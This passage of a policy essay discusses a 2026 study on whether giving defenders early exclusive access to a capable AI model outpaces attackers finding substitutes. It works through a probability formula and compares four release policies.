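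Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, allows for this by letting attackers find a substitute on their own at a random time. Holding a model back gives attackers the advantage in access if they usually find substitutes sooner than ordinary defenders do. A period of exclusive access helps a defender only if the defender puts protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. The probability of that is

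m ÷ (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

where m is the defender's rate of deployment per year, s is the attackers' rate of finding a substitute and t is the exclusive period in years. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year period succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, and extending it indefinitely would hardly help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies one cause of slow deployment, which is that AI tools lack standard quality checks. Operators of critical services need such checks before they can rely on a tool, while attackers can do without them.

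In the earlier example, defenders take two months on average and attackers take six. With public release after six months, the formula gives about 74 per cent. If attackers take only five months, the result falls to about 70 per cent. A developer could make up for that drop by reaching about 5 per cent more defenders, whereas the simple calculation requires a third more fixes.

The two answers differ because they assume different kinds of work. In Commey's formula, each defender has one job to finish, and most finish early, so the last month matters little. The simple calculation assumes a backlog that keeps defenders busy until the end, so each lost month means a full month of repairs not done. Maintainers with thousands of waiting reports are closer to the backlog case, while a water company that needs to install one protective tool is closer to Commey's. Wider access can therefore be worth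 the lost time for the water company even when it is not for the maintainers.

Commey also compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the model's parameters with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, early access for selected defenders followed by such a release in 31 per cent, continued controlled access in 18 per cent and release with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the assumptions and are not the odds that a policy is right. When Commey narrowed or widened those ranges, the share for controlled access varied from 8 to 32 per cent.
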